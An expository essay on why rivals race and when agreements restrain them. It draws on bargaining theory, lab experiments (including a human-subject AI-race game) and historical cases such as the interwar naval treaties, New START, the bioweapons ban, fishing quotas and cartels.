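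Uncertainty about strength is harder to deal with. Suppose the laggard may have discovered a secret method that raises its chance of winning from 20% to 50%, and the leader thinks there is a 10% chance that it has. Racing again costs each side 10. A laggard with the method will demand at least 40, but the leader expects 67 on average from racing. Together they want 107, which is more than the prize of 100, so no split satisfies both.

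The laggard could prove its strength by revealing the method, but then the leader could copy it. If copying restored the leader's 80% chance, the laggard could expect at most 30, so it does better to keep the method secret and race for an expected 40. Refusing a low offer might also suggest that the laggard had the method. But if the leader raised its offer after every refusal, laggards without the method would refuse too.

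A deal would be possible here if the leader were more suspicious. If it thought there was at least a one-in-three chance that the laggard had the method, it would expect no more than 60 from racing. It would then accept a 60-40 split, and so would the laggard, whether or not it had the method.

Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the odds were even. Japan knew more about both armies, thanks to better intelligence and its own recent military reforms. Fearon argues that Japan couldn't use this knowledge to get concessions, because Russia had no reason to believe Japan's claims about the quality of its forces, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder.

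Private information can also prevent beneficial deals in ordinary trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) considered a buyer and a seller who each know only what an item is worth to themselves. If either might value it more, no voluntary procedure can ensure a sale every time the buyer's value is higher, unless an outsider contributes money. For example, if each value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, then under the best possible rules they trade only when the buyer values the item at least 25 more than the seller does.

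This theorem doesn't apply directly to races. A buyer and seller may have nothing to gain from trading, but racers always save something by not racing. A racer's hidden strength also affects its rival's chances, while a buyer's private value doesn't change what the item is worth to the seller. Still, racers also need an incentive to be honest, and the savings from a deal may be too small to provide one. With the secret method, an outsider that wanted to prevent the race could contribute the missing 7.

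### Holding out for better terms

Patience helps rivals keep an agreement, but it can make them slower to reach one. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) models two states that must agree on one of two deals before they can cooperate. They then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which either can break the deal.

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, suppose the rivals can divide the 6 they get from mutual restraint however they like. The grim trigger deters a rival who gets R from cheating if the discount factor is at least (5 − R)/4. At a discount factor of 0.5, only an equal split of 3 each is enforceable, so there is nothing to bargain over. At 0.9, a rival will keep to the deal for as little as 1.4, so the other's share can be as high as 4.6. More patient rivals can therefore sustain more deals, including very unequal ones, but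 each also has more to gain by holding out for a better share.

To see how long two rivals might hold out, suppose only two deals are available. One gives the first rival 60 a year and the second 40, and the other reverses the shares. Until one side gives in, each loses 10 a year. A side that gives in gets 40 a year instead of losing 10, so each year of waiting leaves it 50 worse off. A side that outlasts its rival gets an extra 20 a year for good, which is worth 200 today at a discount rate of 10% a year.

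Each side is indifferent between waiting and giving in when the other gives in at a rate of 0.25 a year, because the expected yearly gain from waiting (0.25 × 200 = 50) then equals the yearly loss. If both give in at this rate, they take two years on average to agree. At a discount rate of 5%, the better deal is worth 400, so each side gives in half as often and the average wait is four years. On average, neither side does better than if it had given in at once, because the loss from waiting cancels out the advantage of the better deal.

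Patient rivals don't always wait this long. In some equilibria, one side gives in immediately. Rivals who can offer a compromise, such as 50 each, may also agree at once, especially if they know each other's costs. If they don't know each other's costs, they may still hold out to show that they are strong enough to deserve better terms. Fearon acknowledges that it is unclear from bargaining theory how patience affects delay when many deals are possible.

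When rivals are unsure how much each other loses without a deal, the one that loses less holds out longer and usually gets the terms it wants. A leader may therefore delay, expecting the laggard to give in first. In 1955, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely. He thought this gave the United States bargaining power that it should not give up for little in return. Fearon takes this as evidence that the early Cold War arms race was partly a contest over the terms on which it would end.

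A credible deadline can limit the delay. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, governments made the key concessions only just before the American negotiators' authority from Congress expired. In the later Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let several such deadlines pass while each waited for the other to back down over farm subsidies.

Shorter agreements also give rivals less reason to hold out for better terms. If the deal in the example lasted only one year, the better terms would be worth at most 20, and waiting would use up part of that year. But a shorter agreement leaves less time to punish cheating. And if the rivals expect later agreements to copy the terms of the first, they still have reason to fight over those terms.

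Disputes over terms may look like a bigger obstacle than cheating simply because studies of serious negotiations leave out many of the cases in which fear of cheating prevented a deal. Fearon points out that states have little reason to bargain seriously over a deal they think nobody could enforce.

### Which measure to limit

Rivals with different strengths may also disagree about what to limit. Suppose one state has 60 missiles and 40 bombers, and the other has 40 missiles and 60 bombers. They compete for a prize of 100, and each state's chance of winning equals its share of all the weapons. Without a treaty, each has a 50% chance of winning and spends 10 to stay in the race, so its expected payoff is 40. Suppose any of the treaties below would cut that cost to 2.

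| Limit for each state | Payoff of the state with more missiles | Payoff of the state with more bombers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 40 |
| 40 missiles | 42 | 54 |
| 40 bombers | 54 | 42 |
| 40 of each | 48 | 48 |

Both states would gain from any of these limits, but each prefers to limit the weapon that the other has more of. If they negotiate over one weapon at a time, each may hold out for the limit it prefers, just as it would over money. Limiting both weapons is an obvious compromise, but it requires a way to check both.

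If the two states can check only missiles, they can still preserve the balance by setting unequal limits. If the limit is 40 for the state with more missiles and 20 for the other, each has 80 weapons in total and expects 48. The great powers set unequal ratios for their battleships between the world wars. But the state with the lower limit may find such terms hard to defend at home, even if they leave its chances unchanged.

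A single limit on all weapons would let each state choose its own mix, but the states would first need to agree on how many missiles a bomber is worth. Each state has reason to exaggerate the value of the weapon that the other has more of, because a higher value uses up more of the other's allowance.

Satellites could already check compliance when the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the SALT I arms control agreement of 1972. Fearon concludes that the main obstacles to a deal were disputes over limits on missile defences and, more importantly, over which offensive missiles to count and how many each side could have.

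## What do experiments with people show?

People hold back more often when restraint can be an equilibrium, but many race anyway. How many race depends heavily on what they would lose if they held back and the other side didn't. Experimenters have tested this mostly with the prisoner's dilemma, but also with shared resources, contests and, recently, a simulated race to develop technology.

### How the future affects restraint

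Testing the theory of repeated games requires a game with no known last round. Experimenters usually end the game at random, with a fixed chance of continuing after each round that the players know. For a player who cares only about the expected payoff, a 90% chance of another round has the same effect as a discount factor of 0.9.

*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016; final version 2018) is a survey that pools data from 15 papers on the prisoner's dilemma. In these experiments, 2,415 people made 157,170 choices under 32 combinations of payoffs and the probability that a match would continue for another round. A few of these combinations had only one round per match, for comparison. After every round, players saw what their partner had done. They played a series of matches, usually with a new partner each time, so they could learn from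 experience.

Dal Bó and Fréchette's estimates imply that with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, these shares of people would hold back in the first round of a match:

| Chance of another round | First match | Seventh match | Fifteenth match |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 20% | 10% |
| 50% | 51% | 43% | 43% |
| 75% | 56% | 56% | 64% |
| 90% | 58% | 63% | 75% |

Beginners pay little attention to the chance of another round, but experienced players respond strongly to it, which helps explain the discouraging results of early experiments. In 1978, Roth and Murnighan raised the chance of another round from about 10% to 90%, and restraint in the first round rose only from 19% to 36%. Their subjects played one game under each condition, against a programmed opponent.

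If players reason back from a known last round, both should race from the start. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó compared games that ended at random with games that had a fixed number of rounds and the same expected length. People held back significantly more when the end was random. But even in games of fixed length, people don't reason all the way back from the end. Restraint is often much more common in the first round than in the last, where it nearly disappears.

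### Why a possible equilibrium is not enough

The grim trigger can sustain restraint if the discount factor is at least (T − R)/(T − P). Dal Bó and Fréchette compared games that meet this condition with games that don't:

| Share holding back in the first round | First match | Seventh match | Fifteenth match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition not met | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| Condition met | 51% | 49% | 53% |

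Most people learn to race when restraint can't be an equilibrium, and about half still race when it can be, even after fourteen matches of practice. These results contradict the assumption, common among economists, that players who could reach a good equilibrium will do so.

One reason is that the condition leaves out S, the payoff for restraining alone. It assumes that a player is certain the other will use the grim trigger. Real players aren't certain, so they also care about how much they would lose if they restrained and the other raced.

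A stricter test, called risk dominance, supposes that the other player is equally likely to use the grim trigger or always race. The grim trigger is then the better choice if the discount factor is at least

(T − R + P − S)/(T − S).

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, restraint can be an equilibrium if another round is likely enough. A stricter test is whether holding back until the other player defects is at least as good as always defecting, when the other player is equally likely to follow either strategy. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the chance of another round must be at least 0.6 to pass this test, compared with 0.5 for restraint to be an equilibrium. In games that pass the stricter test, 63% of people held back at the start of the fifteenth match, compared with 20% in games that fail it. Dal Bó and Fréchette find that in games where restraint can be an equilibrium but fails the stricter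 test, people hold back about as rarely as they do in a single-round game.

Even the stricter test leaves large differences unexplained. Two of the games had a continuation probability of 0.875, and both passed it. If their payoffs are rescaled so that mutual restraint pays 3 and mutual racing pays 1, they look like this:

| | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff for racing alone | 3.67 | 4 |
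| Payoff for restraining alone | 0.33 | −6 |
| Confidence needed to hold back | 5% | 35% |
| Share holding back in the seventh match | 86% | About a third |

The temptation to race is nearly the same in both games, but being exploited is far worse in the second. Players hold back at high rates only when restraint is worthwhile even if they are quite doubtful about the other side. Reducing what a rival loses by being cheated can therefore increase restraint, even if cheating remains just as profitable. In Jervis's account of the security dilemma, a strong defence reduces this loss for states.

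### What players learn and how they punish

Players learn from the partners and matches they happen to get, so experience doesn't always lead to restraint. If a player's last partner held back in the first round, the player is 12 percentage points more likely to hold back in the first round with the next partner. A match that lasts ten rounds longer raises the chance of restraint in the next match by about 6 percentage points. So two groups playing the same game could develop different habits because of early luck.

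Three simple strategies account for most of the play in 15 of the 17 treatments for which Dal Bó and Fréchette report estimates: always racing, the grim trigger, and tit for tat, which means holding back in the first round and then copying the other player's last move.

In a 2015 experiment, players specified their strategies in advance. With the same payoffs, 53% chose to always race when the chance of another round was 50%, and 14% did when it was 90%. The share who chose the grim trigger was higher at the 90% chance, at 17% compared with 6%, as was the share who chose tit for tat, at 39% compared with 5%.

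So people do punish breaches, as the theory requires. But a player following tit for tat may have to punish when they would do better not to, so the threat isn't always credible in the sense of subgame perfection. Players may not think that far ahead, or may not need to if a partner expects the punishment anyway.

Players seem to hold back mainly for strategic reasons. Reuben and Suetens (2012) let players make their choice depend on whether the current round was the last. Players held back less in the last round, and very few did so even when they knew that their partner was holding back. In a survey by Dreber and colleagues (2014), most players said their main motive was to earn the most points in the long run.

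### Talk and penalties in a shared resource

The players in these games mostly couldn't talk. In one exception that Dal Bó and Fréchette describe, Embrey and colleagues (2013) let partners propose and agree to a non-binding joint plan. In most experiments, people who hold back in their first match are more likely to hold back later. In this one, that link disappeared once the researchers accounted for whether partners had agreed to cooperate. Some of what looks like a cooperative character may therefore be a willingness to act without knowing what the other side will do.

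The political scientist Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues studied talk in larger groups that share a resource, such as a fishing ground. *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom, 1998) describes the basic game, in which each person divides a number of tokens per round between harvesting the resource and outside work at a fixed wage. The more tokens the group puts into harvesting, the less each of those tokens earns.

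Suppose eight people share a resource. Each token they put into outside work pays 1, and each token they put into harvesting pays 19 minus the total number of tokens the group puts into harvesting. The group does best by putting 9 tokens into harvesting, which earns 81 more than outside work would. In equilibrium, each person puts in 2, and the group's 16 tokens earn only 32 more, or 40% of the maximum gain. If the group put in more than 18, they would all be better off if nobody harvested.

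In Ostrom's experiments, people with 10 tokens each achieved on average 37% of the maximum benefit from the shared resource, but people with 25 tokens each achieved −3%. In the example, extra tokens wouldn't change the equilibrium, because people would put them into outside work. But the groups with 25 tokens each overused the resource so heavily that they lost the whole benefit of having it.

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, then changed the rules in three ways:

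- People could talk, either once or repeatedly.
- People couldn't talk but had repeated opportunities to penalise each other.
- People talked once and then had repeated opportunities to penalise each other.

Nobody outside the group enforced anything. If people cared only about their own earnings and knew the game would end, neither promises nor threats of penalties should have helped, because nobody would have had a reason to carry them out in the last round.

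Ostrom and colleagues conclude that self-governance is possible, and Ostrom later argued that the experiments contradict the standard picture of people as selfish and short-sighted. Communication and penalties may not be equally useful, though. *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) reports on a later study, co-authored by Ostrom, in which participants controlled figures on a screen and shared a stock of tokens. Communication did more good than penalties in that experiment.

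Talk may help people understand the game, judge whom to trust and feel part of a group. It can also make breaking a promise less attractive. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, suppose that breaking a promise to someone who keeps theirs feels as bad as losing 2.5. Racing alone is then worth 2.5, less than the 3 each player gets when both hold back, so the game becomes a stag hunt, in which promises help more. A government or firm may not feel this loss, especially if the people who made the promise have been replaced.

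### Effort and risk in contests

The groups with 25 tokens did worse than equilibrium predicts for a game of this kind. People in contest experiments also spend more than the equilibrium amount, and even moderate overspending can substantially reduce their earnings. If two rivals in a Tullock contest for a prize of 100 each spent 50% more than the equilibrium amount, each would net 12.5 on average instead of 25.

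*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reviews experiments in which people took greater risks in a contest when their chance of winning was low or when the winner took more of the prize. The paper's own experiment combines this kind of contest with repeated choices about safety.

### A race between two companies

In their experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han paired online volunteers and told them to imagine running rival technology companies. They recruited 471 people between June 2024 and July 2025, and analysed the choices of 338. In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development at the same time. A safe choice moved a player 1 step ahead and an unsafe one 1.5 steps. After round five, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so races lasted nine rounds on average.

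Players earned a little in every round:

- 1 each if both were safe
- 2 each if both were unsafe
- 2.4 for the unsafe player and 0.6 for the safe one if their choices differed.

The player who had gone further at the end won 100, or they got 50 each if they tied. But a winner, unlike a loser, could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, which was fixed for each pair.

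If each player followed one course for the whole race, the average payoffs over nine rounds would be:

| Maximum risk | Both safe, each | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival | Both unsafe, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

At a maximum risk of 10%, there is no dilemma, because the players do slightly better if both are unsafe. At 60% and 90%, this simplified race is a stag hunt.

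Players who can change course could instead start safe and then copy the rival's last move. If both do this, each gets 59. If one starts unsafe and then copies, the two take turns playing unsafe, and the one who started unsafe is half a step ahead whenever the race ends after an odd number of rounds. That player gets about 62 if the maximum risk is 60%, but only 47 if it is 90%. Among the four strategies that Fernández Domingos and Han consider, starting safe and then copying is the only equilibrium at 90%, but it isn't one at 60%.

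### What the players did

Players chose unsafe development 64% of the time at a maximum risk of 10%, and 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% condition after seeing the first results. Before collecting the data, they had predicted that players would choose unsafe development less often at 90% than at 60%, but players did not. They had also predicted that players' attitudes to risk, measured by a separate choice between gambles, would influence how often they chose unsafe development, but found no significant link.

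The researchers then looked for other patterns in the data, and the clearest was that players tended to follow their rivals. In one analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just made one. A player who would otherwise make the unsafe choice half the time would then make it about 70% of the time.

This may overstate how much players reacted to each other. Two cautious players will both choose safe actions, and two reckless players will both choose unsafe ones, even if they ignore each other. The effect was weaker in another analysis that allowed for such lasting differences between pairs, and it narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). Fernández Domingos and Han also warn that these are only associations, because each choice depends on everything that happened earlier in the race.

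The evidence that falling behind makes people act less safely is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe development, those further behind were more likely to switch to unsafe development. This result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). If a player had just chosen unsafe development, the pattern disappeared or slightly reversed. Winners also tended to make unsafe choices more often than losers, as expected when unsafe choices are faster.

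Every player in the experiment had a rival, so the results can't show how much of the risk-taking was due to competition. Players also couldn't make agreements or punish each other, and a player's setback couldn't harm anyone else. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest adding commitments, monitoring, liability and a coordinated slowdown in future experiments, which would test more directly whether an agreement can stop a race.

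### Fitting a model to the results

Fernández Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model in which players copy strategies that earn more. Its four strategies are always safe, always unsafe, and two that copy the rival's last move, one starting safe and the other unsafe. If one strategy earns D more than another, a player using the poorer strategy switches to the better one with probability

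1/(1 + e^(−βD)).

Here β measures how strongly people respond to payoffs. Players also occasionally switch to a strategy at random.

With β at 2, even a small difference in earnings makes switching almost certain. When the maximum risk is 10%, the most common strategy is then to always be unsafe. At 60% it is to start unsafe and then copy, and at 90% it is to start safe and then copy. These strategies are close to what players would choose if they worked out their best replies.

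The model fits people's actual choices much better with β at 0.01. At that value, earning 50 more raises the chance of switching only from 50% to 62%, and all four strategies remain in use. The model reproduces the larger drop in unsafe choices between 10% and 60% and the small difference between 60% and 90%. But this fit requires assuming that people respond only weakly to payoffs, so it gives limited support to the idea that they chose their strategies for the payoffs.

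### From volunteers to states

It is hard to know how far these results apply to firms and governments. The prize in the AI race was worth only £2, and a player who gave up a safe 59 for an average of 7 lost only about £1. Dal Bó and Fréchette find that the scale of payoffs made no significant difference to restraint in the experiments they pooled, but all of those experiments used laboratory payments, so they don't show how leaders behave when they fear losing a war.

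Critics also object that students and online volunteers are unlike the people who run companies or countries. Dal Bó and Fréchette find no robust evidence that gender, economics training, patience, attitudes to risk or personality affects restraint in games where restraint can be an equilibrium. Intelligence may matter in some games. In an experiment by Proto and colleagues (2014), groups with higher test scores learned to hold back when another round was likely, while other groups did not. Even so, a government, unlike an individual, has to get a policy past rival agencies and voters, and the leader who signs an agreement may not be in office to keep it.

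Short games are less of a problem than they seem, because the theory depends on the chance of another round, not the game's length. Differences in experience may be a bigger problem. The theory predicts behavior best among people who have played many matches, but a state usually faces a given arms race only once, so its leaders may behave more like players in their first match, who barely respond to the chance of another round. However, leaders have advisers and history to learn from, which the volunteers lacked.

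Experimenters reply to these objections that in a laboratory they can change one condition and leave the rest alone. Outside it, nobody can measure a rival's discount factor or know exactly what the rival has seen, so it is very hard to tell why restraint succeeded or failed. Dal Bó and Fréchette advise paying more attention to differences between conditions than to exact levels of cooperation. On that view, the experiments give us reason to expect more restraint when being cheated does less harm, but not to predict that 75% of states would honour a treaty.

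Ostrom points to many communities outside the laboratory that have managed forests, fisheries and water for long periods under rules they made themselves. In Nepal, Lam (1998) studied more than 100 irrigation systems and found higher crop yields in crude, farmer-run systems of mud, rock and timber than in modern ones run by national agencies. These cases support the finding that groups can govern themselves, but the farmers had advantages that rivals in an arms race often lack. Ostrom notes that successful communities tend to admit people who live nearby and have a long-term stake in the resource, and to choose rules that are easy to monitor.

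## How have agreements to restrain real races fared?

Agreements have restrained real races for years and sometimes decades, but mostly in whatever was easiest to count. Under the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s, the great powers almost stopped building battleships and competed in cruisers instead. Price cartels last longer than many economists expected. The ban on biological weapons, which are very hard to count, did not stop the Soviet Union from secretly building a huge programme.

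| Agreement | What it limited | How a breach could come to light | What a cheat risked | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval treaties | Battleships, later most warships | Shipyards are hard to hide | Rivals building more | 1922–1936 |
| ABM Treaty | Missile defences | Satellites | Rivals building more | 1972–2002 |
| New START | Long-range nuclear weapons | Satellites, inspections | Rivals building more | 2011–2026 |
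| Biological Weapons Convention | Biological weapons | Spies, defectors, accidents | Very little | Since 1975 |
| Individual fishing quotas | Each crew's catch | Officials check landings | Fines | As long as the government keeps them |
| Price cartels | Prices and output | Members report their sales | Retaliation, or payments to other members | 5 to 8 years on average |

### Battleships and cruisers

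After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning expensive new battleships. In the Washington Treaty of 1922, they agreed with France and Italy to limit the total tonnage of their capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). The limits were 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. The powers scrapped many ships and, with a few exceptions, agreed to build no new capital ships for ten years.

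The treaty had no inspectors. A country could hardly build a battleship in secret, but it could more easily hide a ship's exact weight. When the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* put into Gibraltar for repairs in 1936, the British discovered that it was well over the weight limit for cruisers, but Italy suffered no real penalty.

The larger problem was that the treaty did not limit the number or total tonnage of smaller warships. According to Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, Britain wanted 70 cruisers to police its empire, far more than the United States or Japan would accept, and the dispute became so heated that the negotiators dropped these limits. The treaty limited only individual ships, to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, and navies soon began building cruisers right up to that limit. Britain also tried to ban submarines, but France objected.

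In 1927, the United States, Britain and Japan met in Geneva to limit cruisers, but the talks failed. The Americans wanted large cruisers with 8-inch guns, while the British wanted more, smaller ones. They compromised in London in 1930. In the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, the five Washington powers also agreed to postpone replacing their old capital ships until after 1936. The United States, Britain and Japan accepted caps on cruisers, destroyers and submarines, with a separate, tighter cap on cruisers with the larger guns. Japan and the United States then built big cruisers with fifteen 6-inch guns each.

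Japan ended the system openly. Many of its naval officers had resented the unequal ratio from the start and wanted a fleet equal to the American and British ones. In December 1934, Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the Washington Treaty. Britain, France and the United States signed a new treaty in 1936 that limited battleship guns to 14 inches, or 16 inches if any Washington power refused to accept the lower limit by April 1937. Japan refused, and that year it began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons.

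The interwar naval treaties probably prevented much of the waste of a race in capital ships for over a decade, because each power avoided an expensive building programme that the others would have matched. Some of the money went into cruisers instead. Nobody knows how much the powers would have spent without the treaties, and weak public finances might have slowed them anyway.

### Missiles and warheads

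In 1972, the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced two agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, one of which froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Each side could check the other's compliance by satellite and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. But the freeze did not limit warheads. Both sides put several on each missile, and the total number of warheads rose sharply during the 1970s. These missiles also made striking first more attractive, since one warhead could destroy a missile carrying several.

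The other agreement, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, limited defences against missiles. A state that can shoot down some incoming missiles gives its rival a reason to build more, so the limits removed one motive for building missiles. In 1983, American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside the Soviet Union, where the treaty did not allow it. The Soviet Union denied the breach until 1989, when it agreed to dismantle the radar. The United States complained throughout but stayed in the treaty. It withdrew in 2002, after giving six months' notice, because it wanted defences against missiles from smaller states.

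New START also limited warheads. According to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*, the United States and Russia could each deploy up to 1,550 long-range nuclear warheads and 700 missiles and bombers to carry them, and could inspect each other's sites. Inspections, the treaty's main means of verification, stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In 2023, Russia suspended its participation but said it would keep to the limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

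Two days later, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, an episode of their arms control podcast, discussed a reported handshake deal under which the two governments would do nothing drastic for six months while they talked about a successor. The governments seemed to agree on little about what the successor should contain. Six months after the expiry, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that there was no dialogue at all. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), whose title means "How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good", explains that Moscow had offered to keep the main limits for a time, but Washington preferred to seek a better agreement that included China.

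Tuổi Trẻ's *Nga cảnh báo thế giới bước vào thời kỳ nguy hiểm* describes the offer as one more year of the warhead limits and reports that the United States and Russia hold about 87% of the world's nuclear weapons. A deal between the two would cover most of these weapons, but each government worries about countries outside it. In October 2026, the Kremlin's spokesman called for urgent talks and said that Russia could not ignore the British and French arsenals. VietNamNet also reports that France had announced earlier that year that it would enlarge its arsenal and stop publishing its size. Adding countries would make an agreement more complete, but each new party could hold out for better terms.

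*Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that the leaders of Russia, China and the United States met in Shenzhen in November, agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, and reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. This shared principle doesn't limit how many weapons any country may have.

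### The ban on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, forbids its members to develop, make or stockpile biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A country that suspects a breach can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any action against itself.

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. It hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make civilian drugs and vaccines. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak from a weapons plant, but they couldn't prove it and had little idea how large the programme was. They learned much more in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed one of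 the programme's institutes, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

The other side therefore took about 14 years to learn the scale of the breach. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, even rivals with a discount factor of 0.95 a year could tolerate a detection lag of at most 13 years, and few governments are likely to be that patient.

Discovery brought little punishment either. The United States and Britain pressed Russia to open its sites, but neither restarted its own weapons programme. President Nixon had ended the American one in 1969, before the convention existed. The United States already had nuclear weapons and did not want poorer countries to develop a cheap alternative. That gave it reason to hold back whatever the Soviet Union did, so it could not credibly threaten to race in response.

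The convention probably did little to restrain these two rivals, because the United States would have held back anyway and the Soviet Union did not hold back. The ban may still have discouraged other countries, but their restraint is also hard to verify, since the same equipment can produce vaccines or weapons.

### The race to fish

Governments can stop overfishing without stopping the race among crews. They often cap the year's total catch and close the season once the fleet reaches the cap, so each crew tries to catch as much as it can before then. Nowlis and van Benthem (2012), in *Do Property Rights Lead to Sustainable Catch Increases?*, explain that this can leave too many people chasing too few fish. Governments often respond by limiting the number of licences, but licence holders can still race by buying bigger boats and more gear. Limits on how much a boat can catch in a month or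 two reduce but don't eliminate this rivalry.

Alaska's halibut season lasted for months in the early 1970s. By the early 1990s, the fleet could catch its limit so quickly that officials opened the main fishing grounds for only two or three days a year. Crews had to fish on those days even in dangerous weather, and so much halibut arrived at once that most of it had to be frozen instead of sold fresh.

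The fishing race works like a Tullock contest if each crew's share of the fish equals its share of the total extra spending on speed. Ten crews racing for a catch worth 100 would then net 1 each, instead of the 10 each would get if none raced. The limit on the total catch protects the fish but does not narrow this gap.

In 1995, Alaska introduced individual quotas for halibut, which gave each crew a fixed share of the total catch in advance, so a crew gained no extra fish by getting there first. The season grew to about eight months. The agreement was binding, since officials could check what each boat landed and fine crews that exceeded their quotas, and a crew could not escape the limit by refusing to sign.

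Being able to sell their quotas may also encourage crews to protect the fish. A permanent share of the catch is worth more if the fishery is expected to stay productive, so its owner has a reason to support a cautious limit on the total catch. A crew without such a share may prefer a large catch now, even if it leaves fewer fish for later.

Costello, Gaines and Lynham (2008), in *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?*, compared fisheries with and without individual quotas, using records from 11,135 fisheries between 1950 and 2003. They counted a fishery as collapsed in any year when its catch was less than 10% of its highest on record. About 27% of all the fisheries had collapsed by 2003, but the rate among the 121 with individual quotas was about half the rate among the rest.

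Governments may have introduced quotas where fish were already doing better. Many of the quota fisheries were in Alaska, Iceland, New Zealand and Australia. The researchers therefore compared them with fisheries in the same ecosystems or for similar species, and compared fisheries before and after they adopted quotas. In the matched comparisons, each extra year of quotas lowered the chance of collapse by about 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points. The share of fisheries without quotas that had collapsed rose by about 0.5 points a year, so quotas roughly halted the trend. If every fishery had adopted quotas in 1970 with the same effect, only 9% would have been in collapse by 2003.

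Nowlis and van Benthem doubt that quotas explain all of the difference between the two groups of fisheries. Some fisheries in the comparison group had no limit on the total catch, so part of the difference may come from setting a limit rather than from dividing it among the crews.

They also question a finding by Heal and Schlenker (2008) that catches tripled in the two decades after quotas began, following an initial drop of only 20%. In standard models of fish stocks, such a small cut could not normally produce such a large recovery. Governments often improve the reporting of catches when they introduce quotas, so part of the increase may come from crews reporting fish they would previously have left out. Better reporting could also affect the results on collapse, because the 2008 study measured collapse by reported catches instead of counting fish.

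Costello, Lynham and colleagues (2010) acknowledge in *Economic Incentives and Global Fisheries Sustainability* that later studies both support and challenge their findings. The evidence that quotas save fish is weaker than the evidence that they raise crews' profits.

### Cartels without courts

Price cartels, unlike fishing quotas, usually have no outside authority to enforce them. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviewed studies of cartels from the 19th and 20th centuries. The cartels lasted about five years on average, with averages for individual samples ranging from 3.7 to 10 years. Many collapsed within a year, but some lasted for decades.

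Levenstein and Suslow closely examined 50 cartel episodes in 19 industries and found that cheating ended only three, though many economists since George Stigler in 1964 have expected secret price cuts to destroy cartels. New competitors were the main cause of the breakup in just over a third of the episodes, and bargaining problems in about a quarter. War ended 15%, and legal action a little over 10%. In other samples, which don't separate cheating from disagreement, the two together ended between 24% and 59% of cartels.

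High cartel prices attract free-riders. For example, Chinese producers increased their share of the world market for vitamin B6 from 3% in 1991 to 48% in 1993, and the cartel gave up the following year. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010) includes this case in a study of 81 international cartels that the United States or the European Union had convicted since 1990. The cartels lasted 8.1 years on average, and authorities ended almost 80% of them.

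Cartels work hard to monitor their members. Some sell everything through a joint agency, so no member can secretly cut its price. Others exchange sales figures or send them to a trade association. In the citric acid cartel of the early 1990s, a firm that sold more than its quota had to buy citric acid the next year from a member that had sold less. This purchase costs the offender money without hurting the other members, much like the one-sided penance that Farrell and Maskin propose.

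About a third of the 81 cartels had some scheme of this kind, and they were significantly less likely to break up. Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to fail for reasons other than legal action. Retaliation may not have caused these failures, since a cartel already in trouble has more cheating to punish. But Levenstein and Suslow found in their earlier review that price wars were rarely a sign of a successful cartel. In Green and Porter's model, by contrast, a successful cartel has to start price wars from time to time.

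The threat of punishment can matter even if the members rarely carry it out. American and German bromine producers had agreed to stay out of each other's markets. When war stopped the Germans from exporting, Dow Chemical realised they could no longer retaliate and began selling in regions reserved for them.

The evidence on patience is mixed. In *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, Levenstein and Suslow studied more than 500 cartels that the US government prosecuted between 1961 and 2013. The cartels were more likely to break up when real interest rates were high, as the theory predicts. In the study of 81 international cartels, market interest rates had no apparent effect, but a member close to bankruptcy made a cartel less stable.

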